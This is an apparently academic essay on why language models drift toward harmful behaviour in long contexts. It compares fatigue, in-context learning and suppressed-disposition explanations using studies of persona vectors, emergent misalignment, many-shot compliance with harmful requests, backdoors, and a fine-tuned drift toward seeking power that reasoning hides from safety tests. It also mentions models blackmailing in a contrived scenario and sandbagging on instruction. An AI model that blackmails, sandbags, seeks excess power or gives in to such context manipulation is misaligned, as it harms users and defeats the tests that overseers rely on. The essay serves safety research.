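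Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract a working vector for "evil" after only 0.22% of pretraining. Adding vectors from these early stages to the activations of the finished, post-trained model still made it behave worse. Post-training had weakened the trait without replacing the direction. The first stage of post-training, in which the model imitates good answers, reduced only impoliteness. Evil and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) dropped at the direct preference optimization (DPO) stage. The researchers conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". They found a similar pattern in a second model, Apertus-8B.

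This shows that a model keeps the ability to write a cruel character after post-training, but it is weak evidence about how models behave in conversations. Adding a vector to a model's activations forces a change that user messages might never produce. A model also needs some representation of cruelty to follow a novel or recognise that a request is cruel, so erasing that representation would probably make the model less safe.

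Other experiments suggest that post-training has effects well beyond the Assistant's own replies. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) found that the Assistant's preference for harmless tasks over harmful ones also influenced the text that models predicted for the user. This is evidence against the view that the Assistant is only a mask the model wears on its own turns. Base models showed little or no such preference. It emerged in post-training and grew with model size.

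Marks and colleagues give an example of the same effect. They wrote a user message in which a coin flip would decide the task, with heads for a probability question about dice and tails for a program to poison a city's water supply. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the message, which broke off just before the result. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

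So post-training does more than suppress an old character, because it also gives the model a new preference that extends to text it was never trained to write. However, Marks and colleagues also found that when text isn't formatted as a chat, post-trained models usually continue it much as base models do. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file.

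### The Assistant Axis

These experiments examine what training changed, but not how a model changes during a conversation, which Lu and colleagues measured in January 2026. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from editor to oracle, and answer 240 questions in each role under five different system prompts. They asked, for example, how the model views people who take credit for others' work, because a sarcastic character would answer differently from a diplomatic one. An automatic judge picked out the answers in which the model had taken on the role.

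For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the model's activations over these answers. They did the same for answers that the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two kinds of average:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}},$$

where $\bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$ is the mean over all the roles that the model fully adopted. The further a reply's activations lie in the direction of $v$, the closer the model is to its default persona.

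The researchers also calculated the direction along which the roles differed most from one another. It lined up fairly well with the axis, so they would have found a similar direction without looking for the Assistant. Roles such as consultant and reviewer lay near the Assistant's end, while ghosts, bards and sea monsters lay near the other.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis existed before post-training by taking it from two post-trained models and adding it to the activations of their base versions. When the base models then completed phrases such as "My job is to", they described therapists and consultants more often and religious callings less often. So the axis already represents helpful people in base models, and post-training adds the association with being an AI.

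This supports the claim that post-training builds on what pretraining left. But the good character also originates in pretraining, which is hard to reconcile with the view that bad behaviour comes from pretraining and good behaviour from post-training.

When Lu and colleagues pushed the models toward the other end of the axis, away from the Assistant, harmful answers became only slightly more common. The prompts in this test already drew harmful answers 65–89% of the time, though, which left limited room for an increase. The push also made the models adopt other identities more readily. Qwen 3 32B, told to act as an economist, normally replied that Alibaba had developed it, but after the push it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

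### What moves a model along the axis?

Lu and colleagues generated 100 conversations of each kind with each of three simulated users. With all three, therapy-like and philosophical conversations caused more drift than coding, so the difference doesn't come from one user's style. Models moved furthest from the Assistant when users demanded accounts of inner experience, asked for a particular literary voice or revealed something painful. One user described going to a pottery class with hands that shook badly. Models stayed where they were when users asked for a checklist or an edit.

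The latest message predicted a model's position on the axis well, but hardly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This counts against the idea that conversations steadily drain something. Suppose each message $m_t$ used up an amount $c(m_t)$ of some resource, and the model's position $x_t$ reflected how much was left:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} - c(m_t).$$

Lu and colleagues found that the latest message predicts the position well and the change in position less well. If something were being used up over the conversation, the reverse should hold, because the position would depend on everything used up so far.

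Their result is weaker than it looks, because each message also depends on the conversation before it. A user's tenth message about a trauma is usually more intimate than the first, partly because the model's earlier replies encouraged it. The message therefore carries information about the history, which the analysis credits entirely to the message. The researchers also pooled about 15,000 messages per model from all four kinds of conversation, so distinguishing coding from therapy conversations would predict much of the model's position. And if consecutive messages are alike, most of the small changes between replies will be unpredictable noise. The result rules out simple fatigue, but earlier turns could still matter a good deal.

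One of the paper's case studies is harder to explain by depletion. A prompt had made Qwen 3 32B act as a broker of inside information, and at first the model answered every unethical question. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the model's activations moved back into the Assistant's range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, the model refused in half of the repeated runs. The longer conversation had partly restored its safe behaviour, whereas depletion should have weakened it further.

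### Long coding sessions

The finding of little drift in coding comes from conversations with simulated users that lasted at most 15 turns. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real coding-agent sessions, mostly of software work, with up to 2,484 user turns. They copied the context at several points and added an unrelated question to the copy, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure.

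Of 23 models tested on one of these sessions, 17 sounded clearly less like a standard assistant after the real session than after the filler. For example, a model that said after the filler that it had no preferences might choose Python after the real session. Answers to simple factual questions did not change in this way.

The drift did not increase with session length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed most of it after a single step of the session, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed it by step 25, and Claude Opus 4.1 never clearly showed it in 1,500 steps. Over all 57 sessions, drift was present at the earliest point measured and then declined slightly. Shuffled sessions and unrelated sessions had about the same effect as the real one. The drift apparently depended on the kind of text rather than its amount or the session's particular history.

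Naming a favourite language harms nobody, so none of this is safety erosion. The average drift over the 57 sessions was also small, and whether there was any depended on which model did the scoring. In the test of 23 models, a Claude model had written the session, so the others may have picked up its style, which would be in-context learning. Newer models varied widely, with Claude Opus 5 drifting more than any other model in the comparison and GPT-6 hardly at all.

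Ding and colleagues also found that restoring a model's position on the Assistant Axis can fail to restore its behaviour. When they pushed the activations of Qwen 3 32B back towards the Assistant's end, the model's position recovered, but its answers scored slightly worse than before. This result comes from one model and one layer, and Lu and colleagues did reduce harmful answers by capping how far activations could move along the axis. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale, not as the one true location of the Assistant. Lu and colleagues doubt that a single direction can capture the whole persona.

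### Narrow examples, broad misbehaviour

The most striking evidence for the disposition explanation is misbehaviour of a kind the model was never shown. In emergent misalignment, a model that learns one narrow bad habit starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. Developers first saw this in training, when a model they had taught to write insecure code also expressed a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that a malicious person might slip security flaws into someone's code, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person.

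They also describe a study of GPT-4o that linked this effect to pretraining. The internal feature that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. The later training seems to have strengthened a kind of character that the model had already learned in pretraining.

Afonin and colleagues reported that examples in the context can do the same without any training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, then investigated what about the examples causes the effect. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight reckless answers to questions about money or extreme sports. In one version, the answers appeared as a series of prompts and responses, with the last response left blank for the model to write. In another, the same answers appeared as excerpts from documents to consult. They then asked questions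 on other subjects and counted the misaligned answers.

On 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, medicine or crime, the model gave misaligned answers 28.6% of the time after the financial examples and 31.4% after the sports examples. When the same advice came as documents, the rates were 1.1% and 1.4%. One question was about loneliness after a move abroad. After the examples, the model recommended cutting off the person's social support to force them to adapt. After the documents, it suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

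Eight answers about money cannot teach a model how a reckless adviser would treat a lonely person. The model must already have learned which attitudes tend to go together, presumably mostly in pretraining. This is the disposition explanation's strongest point. The learning explanation can account for how the examples pointed to a certain kind of adviser, but not for the rest of that adviser's character, which was not in the context.

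Harmful text, however, doesn't bring out such a character merely by being there. If reading bad advice wore down the model's restraint, the documents alone should have produced misaligned answers, but they produced none. Liu and colleagues found that the model had to treat the text as behaviour to continue. When they explicitly asked it to keep up the style and attitude of the financial advice, misaligned answers with the documents rose from 0% to 68%. Asking it to continue safe advice produced no misaligned answers.

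They also placed the bad answers in a genuine chat history, as the model's own earlier replies. This version is the closest to an ordinary conversation, and it had almost no effect. Gemini and Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers to at most 4.8% of unrelated questions, unless the user asked them to continue in the same way. So a chatbot that has given some bad advice about money won't necessarily give bad advice on other subjects.

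Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following could explain much of this. A model that follows instructions will keep behaving badly when told to, even if it has no hidden tendency to do so. The effect also depends heavily on the model. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between examples and documents, and several smaller open models showed no consistent difference even with 128 examples. In Gemini, the effect of the financial examples was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer contexts because the model refused more often. If longer contexts brought out a suppressed disposition, the effect should have grown stronger.

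### Which character would come out?

The main objection to the disposition explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to write many kinds of characters, including saints and bored teenagers as well as bullies. If a long context weakens the Assistant character, nothing so far explains why a cruel character should replace it rather than a kind one. The explanation requires drift towards cruel characters in particular, because drift towards just any character would make models stranger without making them less safe.

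Lu and colleagues have direct evidence for this objection. Roles further from the Assistant generally led to more harmful answers on the next turn, but the angel and demon roles were about equally far from it, and the demon gave harmful answers more often. Moving away from the Assistant makes harmful answers possible, and how often they occur depends largely on which character the model moves to.

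Different models also produce increasingly different text as a conversation gets longer. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of a model debate a controversial topic for 20 turns, then repeated this with other models and topics. The conversations began alike but diverged, and each model's final replies resembled one another more than they resembled any other model's. This also happened when the copies had no sides to defend. They measured how similar the text was, not how safe, but their result doesn't look like many models revealing the same hidden character.

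They also cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, in which more than 90% of conversations between two copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols. If this is how the models behave when nobody directs the conversation, it is eccentric but hardly malicious. Similarly, the fictional characters in *Persistent Personas?* drifted back towards the Assistant and became safer.

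A defender of the disposition explanation can answer that some characters are easier to reach than others. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the vector for evil reached full strength early in pretraining, whereas the one for humour had barely emerged by the end. They suggest that this is because evil is simpler and common online. A bad character could therefore be the nearest alternative in many conversations. But Nguyen's base models had almost no preference between harmful and harmless tasks, which suggests that pretraining leaves a model closer to indifferent than to malicious. An indifferent model would still be dangerous with a user who wants something harmful, but the harmful aim would come from the user.

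The defender can also drop the idea of a single hidden character and claim only that post-training leaves all the characters from pretraining available. That is much easier to believe, and most of the evidence fits it. However, this version no longer predicts that behaviour will get worse as a conversation gets longer. It predicts that the context determines which character appears, as the learning explanation does, but also that the character will have traits nobody in the conversation mentioned. Gemini's advice to the lonely person fits that prediction well. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not show the same effect, so even if their pretraining left such characters behind, a few examples were not enough to bring them out.

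## When does behaviour that appears late count as the model's own disposition?

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) states the simplest account, that a fragile thing is one that would break if struck and a short-tempered person is one who would become angry if provoked. Lewis thought this account was false, but it is a natural starting point.

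If "the context revealed a disposition" means only that the model responds to this context in this way, then everything a language model does reveals a disposition. Because the weights stay fixed, it was already true at turn 1 that the model would probably name the drug dose after that particular conversation. It was just as true that Llama-3.1-8B would come to follow the made-up rule for labelling financial news, though that was hardly a hidden tendency. Because this definition fits every reply, it doesn't support the disposition explanation over fatigue or in-context learning.

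*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) makes this triviality problem worse. It proves, within its own theoretical framework, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can bring it out, with a probability that increases with the prompt's length. Models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so it takes very little for a model to have a tendency to do something in some context. The same model would have such a tendency for both kindness and cruelty.

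Philosophers face a similar problem in defining fragility. Vetter's *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* describes a sturdy concrete block that isn't fragile, even though it would break if it landed on one corner at just the right angle and with just the right force. The example comes from Manley and Wasserman's *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), which proposes that an object is disposed to break when dropped if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which someone drops it. By this standard, breaking in only one case is not enough to make an object fragile, and a glass that would survive one odd kind of fall still counts as fragile.

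### Being able to play a villain

A model can be capable of a behaviour without being disposed to it. Harding and Sharadin argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at something if it "tried". This leaves open whether it would ever try. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare language models to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly, even when improvising. We can't infer from the performance what the actor believes or wants, or how the actor will behave offstage.

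Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on whether AI systems secretly pursue their own goals often confuses what a model can do with what it tends to do. In one experiment, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous information, and it did. This shows that the model can underperform on purpose, but it may have done so only because it was told to. In another, a model blackmailed an employee in a fictional scenario that put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways of reaching its goal. This is little evidence of how often the model would resort to blackmail in a less contrived situation.

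The comparison with an actor is limited because a model has no equivalent of being offstage. Every reply it gives is a response to some context, so we have to infer its dispositions from patterns across contexts. Some philosophers understand human desires in the same way. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a dispositionalist view on which wanting something means having a suitable set of dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. A single reply that gives a drug dose at turn 60 is far from enough to show that a model has such a set.

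### Four possible criteria

If a model gives a dangerous answer, what else must be true before we can say it is inclined to give them?

A behaviour can appear quickly without being the model's own disposition, because its speed depends on how informative the context is as well as on how inclined the model already was. A single instruction to reply in French changes a model's language completely, but nobody would conclude that French had been its suppressed default. The instruction is just very strong evidence about what kind of reply is wanted. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reckless advice appeared after only a few examples, but that alone doesn't show that the model was already inclined to give it.

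Another suggested test is whether the behaviour appears in the base model by default. The unsafe answers that post-training had made less likely in Llama 3.1 8B pass this test, but so do refusals. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and counted the replies that opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their post-trained versions refused 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless requests. In two of the three base models, removing a single direction from the activations almost eliminated refusals, as it does in chat models, so post-training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism.

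One objection is that recent base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot transcripts in their pretraining data, or because developers had filtered out unsafe text. This is plausible for the two models just mentioned. But LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the harmful requests, though more bluntly and sometimes by claiming not to understand. In a further check, reported in the discussion below the post, the older Pythia-12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the two speakers "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt also described the assistant as helpful and polite, it refused all of them, often by claiming incompetence. One commenter remarked that a base model would probably portray a "henchman" as less scrupulous than an "assistant". A base model's default therefore depends on the character the prompt suggests.

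How a model behaves before post-training depends partly on what developers put in the pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding more documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and a weaker effect remained after post-training. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding regular reflections on safety to pretraining reduced the success rate of attacks on a base model from 9.9% to 2.9%, or to 1.0% in another version. A model's behaviour before post-training can help show where a tendency came from, but it doesn't follow that this tendency is more the model's own than one it acquired later.

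Behaviour that spreads to subjects the context never showed looks more like the model's own disposition, but it can also come from playing a role. Gemini's advice to the lonely person is the clearest case of spreading, and Liu and colleagues found the same effect on 35 further questions designed to elicit personality traits. Across four prompt formats, reckless examples produced misaligned answers 51 to 68 percentage points more often than the same text presented as documents. But a model asked to talk like a pirate will also do so on subjects the user never mentioned, such as tax returns, because it is staying in role. Spreading shows that a model has learned which traits go together, but it could have learned this about every character it can write.

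The most demanding criterion is that the behaviour should appear across many ordinary contexts and not only in contrived ones, which is close to Manley and Wasserman's proposal about fragile objects. The persona drift that Lu and colleagues found in therapy-like conversations meets this criterion fairly well. A counterexample is a backdoor, a behaviour that someone trains into a model so that it appears only after a particular trigger. The tendency is real and stable, even though the trigger might never come up in ordinary use. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) discusses experiments in which backdoors survived further safety training, including training that taught a model to hide the behaviour rather than lose it.

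The concrete block has a specific disposition to break when it lands on that corner, but not the general disposition we call fragility. Similarly, a model with a backdoor has a specific dangerous disposition without being generally malicious. A chatbot that names a drug dose in one peculiar conversation out of ten thousand has a specific weakness, while one that does so in most conversations with a persistent user tends to give in. The results of Salmani and Lewis seem to show this broader tendency, at least for the models and requests they tested.

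Frequency across ordinary contexts therefore comes closest to what people usually mean when they call someone callous or kind, and the other criteria are better seen as clues to where a tendency came from. This criterion also allows for degrees, which matters for language models because their replies are partly random. Vetter imagines an object with a 99% chance of breaking in every fall, which is surely fragile even though no fall is certain to break it.

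It is hard to decide which cases to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) points out that there are infinitely many ways to drop a glass, and that it is hard to say what a proportion of them would be. A developer can weight contexts by how often they occur in real use, but then the same model might count as inclined to feed delusions in a companion app and not in a coding tool. That seems to me an acceptable way to describe risk but an odd way to describe a model's character.

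### Suppressed but present

A glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if someone struck it. Philosophers say that the packing masks the disposition. Such cases are one reason many of them reject the simplest account, which says that a glass is fragile if and only if it would break when struck. *On Dispositional Masks* adds that bubble wrap masks a glass's fragility even if nobody ever drops the glass. A tendency can therefore be suppressed without ever having shown itself.

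Calling a chatbot's harmful tendency "suppressed but present" means that something in the weights would produce harmful replies in many ordinary contexts, but post-training prevents this. On this view, a long context weakens the suppression but doesn't create the tendency.

The last part separates the disposition explanation from the learning explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, even though it is dead until then. A context that teaches a model to comply works like this device, whereas one that brings out a suppressed tendency is like unwrapping the glass. In both cases the model starts complying only late in the context, so the late reply alone can't show which occurred.

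The comparison with packing is imperfect, because packing is outside the glass, while post-training changes the model's own weights. Philosophers disagree about whether something inside an object can mask or remove its dispositions. Sungho Choi imagines an object with the microstructure of a fragile glass and another internal property that would destroy this microstructure as soon as anything struck the object. Choi concludes that the object isn't fragile. By the same reasoning, a model whose training reliably stops harmful replies has no hidden tendency to give them, even if its base version tended to give them. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* looks for a middle position, on which only some dispositions allow this kind of internal interference.

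A developer doesn't have to settle this dispute. It is more useful to know which part of the model or its context prevents the behaviour, how easily that part fails, and what the model does when that happens.

### Why would the unguarded state be the real one?

Talk of a model's "true" disposition draws on the old idea that we see who someone is when their guard is down. Philosophers who hold deep-self views of responsibility also think that some motives are more truly a person's own than others, and that people are responsible for actions that express those motives. But they don't generally identify the deep self with the motives a person acts on when self-control fails. In Harry Frankfurt's example, an unwilling addict takes a drug because of a craving he wishes he could resist, and that wish is arguably more his own than the craving is.

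People also tend to see the better side of a person as the true one. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people were more likely to attribute a change in someone's behaviour to that person's true self if the change was morally good. What counted as good depended on participants' own moral and political values. Chambers (2025), in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*, reports that Lee and Feldman confirmed both findings in a large online sample, among both liberals and conservatives. According to FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, the moral effect was 0.20 in the replication, compared with 0.39 in the original, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 is the maximum.

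In *Good Selves, True Selves*, Faraci and Shoemaker connect these judgements to responsibility. In related earlier work, they found that a deprived childhood that left someone ignorant of right and wrong does not reduce praise and blame equally.

If people judged chatbots the same way, they would see the Assistant that refuses at turn 1 as the real one and the model that names a dose at turn 60 as a departure from it. The journalist who talked to Bing concluded roughly the opposite. These experiments were about people, and judgements that follow the observer's values can't be used to determine what is in a model's weights. But the experiments are a good reason to distrust our sense of which behaviour is the "real" one.

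A nurse who snaps at the end of a double shift may have spent years learning to be patient, and may be patient on nearly every other shift. The bad temper came before the patience, but that doesn't make it more authentic. Even if ego depletion were a large effect, it would show only that patience takes effort, and patience that takes effort can still be genuine.

Stability is a better guide than authenticity to whether a behaviour is the model's own disposition. *Functional Emotion Without Character* proposes pushing a model away from its usual behaviour, then releasing it to see whether it returns. Some existing results resemble such a return. Qwen 3 32B moved back towards the Assistant when a user turned from insider trading to ordinary questions, and the characters in *Persistent Personas?* faded over a hundred rounds. In these cases the models returned to the guarded state. A vicious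 disposition can be just as stable as a virtuous one, though, so a return to the usual behaviour doesn't show whether that behaviour is good.

### A tendency that someone planted

A suppressed tendency is easier to study when researchers know how it got there. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) created one by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions with answers, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful.

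Kaplan then asked the model 30 unrelated questions, each in six wordings, about whether it would take more resources, access or influence than its task needed. An automatic classifier counted how often the model declined. Drift is how far this rate fell below that of a version trained only on correct medical advice.

Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers. Kaplan could switch the reasoning off, limit it to 256 tokens or replace it with meaningless filler. The table gives the drift in percentage points.

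| Before the answer | 75% harmful training | 100% harmful training |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 23 | 39 |
| Repeated dots | 15 | 31 |
| A repeated sentence | 15 | 28 |
| The model's own reasoning | 5 | 18 |

A few sentences of reasoning hid about four fifths of the drift in the model with 75% harmful training. In a separate run with much longer reasoning, its drift was about 1 point, too small to detect, compared with 30 points without reasoning. The model's activations had also moved along a direction associated with power-seeking, 71% as far as those of the model trained entirely on harmful advice. However, training only on correct advice also moved the activations a long way in this direction without making the answers worse, so this measurement can indicate harm only when models are compared.

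The model's reasoning was about as well behaved as its answers. It rarely reasoned selfishly and then gave an acceptable answer, so it wasn't covering up selfish plans.

This is the closest example in the evidence to a disposition that is present but kept from showing. The tendency is in the weights, and reasoning keeps it out of the answers, but a single setting turns reasoning off. The tendency also appears well beyond medicine, without any examples in the context. Its immediate cause was fine-tuning rather than pretraining, so a disposition can be the model's own without coming from the base model.

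Kaplan suggests that reasoning may restore the effect of the original safety training, in which case reasoning would mask the effect of the fine-tuning. But the harmful examples contained no reasoning, so the fine-tuning may have mainly changed how the model answers directly. In that case, the model has one disposition when it reasons and another when it doesn't, and reasoning masks neither. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would help decide between these explanations. Part of the effect may also arise because reasoning pushes every version close to a perfect score, which leaves less room for differences, but this can't account for a gap of 30 points.

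"Planted" may also be too strong a word. Kaplan accepts the view that this kind of fine-tuning erodes a model's existing alignment more than it teaches new behaviour. If so, the harmful advice may have uncovered self-interested tendencies that the model had already learned from human writing. Knowing that the fine-tuning caused the change therefore doesn't tell us whether the behaviour was new.

The experiment provides little direct evidence about long contexts, because the drift came from changed weights and appeared in answers to single questions. Kaplan did run one long-context test, giving the original model, without this fine-tuning, 100 harmful medical exchanges written as though it had given the answers itself. Its self-interest score stayed within 1 point of its score after 100 correct exchanges, and none of its 194 answers to new medical questions was harmful. However, it became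 worse at finishing its answers, leaving 46 of 240 medical questions unanswered because it reasoned until it ran out of tokens.

That is weaker evidence against both learning and a surfacing disposition than it looks, because Kaplan ran the test only with reasoning on, the setting that had hidden most of the drift in the fine-tuned models. The result might have been different with reasoning off. On 75% of the questions after the harmful examples, the model's reasoning also mentioned that it was being tested, compared with 39% after the correct examples.

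Kaplan's study shows that a model can pass a safety test in its usual configuration while its weights carry a substantial tendency to fail it. Good behaviour at turn 1 therefore can't rule out a suppressed disposition. Long conversations might bring out such a disposition if they led the model to reason less before answering. Kaplan warns that an input that cuts reasoning short would expose what the fine-tuning had taught, but the experiment didn't test whether long conversations do this.

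## Which experiments can tell the explanations apart?

To separate the explanations, a researcher has to change one thing about a context and keep the rest the same. Nearly everything changes at once in an ordinary long conversation, so Salmani and Lewis couldn't isolate the cause of the decline they measured. The table lists seven things a researcher could vary separately, and what each explanation, in its simplest form, predicts for refusals of harmful requests.

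| What the researcher varies | Fatigue | Learning | Disposition | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, using neutral text | Fewer refusals in longer contexts | No change | No change | Learning and disposition |
| Content of earlier turns, at equal length | No change | Fewer refusals after examples of complying | Fewer refusals after text that suggests a bad character | Learning and disposition, for most contexts |
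| Order of the same examples | No change | Recent examples may count more | Recent examples may count more | Learning and disposition |
| Whether earlier answers appear as the assistant's own | No change | Larger effect if they do | Larger effect if they do | Learning and disposition |
| Base or post-trained model | Only the post-trained model gets worse | Both pick up the behaviour from examples | The base model shows the behaviour sooner, and the post-trained model comes to resemble it | None |
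| Harmful behaviour or an equally unfamiliar harmless one | Refusals weaken, but the model doesn't pick up the harmless behaviour | Both take about as many examples | The harmful behaviour takes fewer examples | None |
| Performance on unrelated tasks | Gets worse as refusals fall | No change | No change | Learning and disposition |

Learning and disposition predict the same result in five of the seven rows, so testing the fatigue explanation is much easier than separating the other two. Most published experiments vary something from those five rows.

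The predictions in the table overlap even more for more complex versions of the explanations. If a long context weakens whatever keeps an old tendency suppressed, the disposition explanation also predicts fewer refusals after neutral text. If older text loses attention as a context grows, the fatigue explanation also predicts that recent examples have more effect than earlier ones.

### Mixing harmful and harmless examples

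The best existing test is Dai and Patel's experiment with mixed examples, because they stated three competing hypotheses and worked out what each predicted. Each hypothesis concerns a context with $N_h$ examples of an assistant answering harmful requests and $N_b$ examples of it answering harmless ones.

Under the total-count hypothesis, the examples teach the model that the assistant complies with any request. A hundred answers about cooking would weaken refusals as much as a hundred harmful answers, and the probability of complying with a new harmful request would depend only on the total number of examples, $N_b + N_h$. Under the harmful-count hypothesis, only $N_h$ matters, because the model already answers harmless requests and learns nothing from more examples of doing so. Under the joint-count hypothesis, the two counts have separate effects, and harmless examples may raise or lower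 compliance.

The total-count hypothesis makes a similar prediction to the fatigue explanation, though none of these hypotheses is the fatigue explanation itself. If length alone weakened refusals, the mix of examples shouldn't matter as long as the total number stayed the same.

Dai and Patel tested Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B on 1,404 harmful requests, each with two random sets of examples. With no examples, GPT-OSS-20B complied with the fewest requests (10.3%) and Llama with the most (33.8%). They then fixed the total number of examples at 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 and varied the proportion that were harmful from none to all.

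The mix of harmful and harmless examples made a clear difference at every total in Llama, OLMo and Gemma, which rules out the total-count hypothesis for those three models. In GPT-OSS-20B the differences were small, though statistically significant at most totals, and they disappeared when Dai and Patel used harmless examples that closely matched the harmful ones. To make the matched examples, they had a model rewrite each harmful request as a safe one with the same sentence structure, so that instructions for building a bomb became instructions for building a PC. The other three models still responded differently to the harmful and harmless examples, so wording and length can't explain their results.

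To choose between the remaining hypotheses, Dai and Patel kept the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32, added harmless ones, and fitted a regression to the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b + 1),$$

where $p$ is the probability of complying. The harmful-count hypothesis predicts that $\beta_2$ is zero. A negative $\beta_2$ means that harmless examples make the model safer, and a positive one means that they make it less safe. Going from 0 to 31 harmless examples multiplies $N_b + 1$ by 32, and so multiplies the odds of complying by $32^{\beta_2}$. The table includes two earlier training stages of OLMo.

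| Model | $\beta_2$ | Change in the odds of complying with 31 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | Down 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | Down 46% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | Up 12% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, final version | −0.012 | No clear effect |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, after imitation training | +0.092 | Up 38% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, after DPO | −0.011 | No clear effect |

By this formula, a compliance rate of 50% in Gemma would fall to about 33%, while a rate of 10% in GPT-OSS-20B would rise to about 11%. The effect in GPT-OSS-20B is too small to matter much in practice.

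Even more surprisingly, Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often after 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples than it did with no examples. Fatigue can't easily explain why a much longer context made the model safer. Neither can the idea that models simply learn to comply, since a quarter of the examples showed the assistant doing what it shouldn't.

Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples make the model more likely to infer that the assistant is helpful and harmless, and so to refuse the harmful request. This is plausible, but the joint-count hypothesis would have fit the results whether harmless examples made models safer or more dangerous. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the other two hypotheses than for this account of what the models inferred.

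### What order and training add

In the main experiments, the harmless examples came first and the harmful ones came just before the new request. Adding harmless examples therefore didn't move the harmful ones further from the request, so distance can't explain the fall in compliance.

Dai and Patel then varied the order of the examples, using 32 of each kind. Compliance was highest when the harmful examples came last, lower when the two kinds alternated or came in random order, and lowest when the harmful examples came first or in the middle. Putting the harmful examples last rather than first raised compliance by 35 percentage points in Gemma, about 19 in Llama and about 13 in OLMo. Order barely affected compliance in GPT-OSS-20B.

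All these contexts had the same examples and the same length, so length can't explain the differences. First and middle positions gave nearly identical results, which suggests that harmful examples have most of their effect when some of them are close to the new request.

This recency effect fits poorly with the Bayesian formula for many-shot contexts, which if anything gives later examples less weight. It fits better with a process that works like a temporary round of training, in which later examples could partly overwrite earlier ones. Varying the order of examples can therefore help show how a model learns from a context, but it provides little evidence about whether the model already had the behaviour.

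Comparing training stages is more informative. OLMo's developers first trained it to imitate good answers, then used DPO (training on preferred and rejected answers) and finally reinforcement learning. After the imitation stage, harmless examples made the model more willing to answer harmful requests, as though refusing still competed with being generally cooperative. This effect disappeared after DPO and did not return in the final version.

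In the strongest version of the disposition explanation, post-training changes only the prior, which is how likely harmful behaviour is at the start of a conversation. Harmless examples should then have kept the same effect after DPO, but from a lower starting point. Instead, DPO seems to have changed how the model responds to harmless examples, which is a problem for this version. The result also fits the earlier finding by Arora and colleagues that DPO changed more than the prior in small models trained on artificial text. However, the comparison covers one family of models, and Dai and Patel did not test a base model, so the question in the table's row on base and post-trained models remains unanswered.

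### Replacing the model's own answers

A model has no record of who wrote the earlier answers in its context, only their labels and style, and few experiments vary the two separately. For example, Dai and Patel generated all the example answers with a version of GPT-OSS-20B altered so that it no longer refused. GPT-OSS-20B was therefore tested on answers in something like its own style, while the other three models were tested on another model's writing. The examples affected GPT-OSS-20B least, although its safety training is a likelier reason than the match in style.

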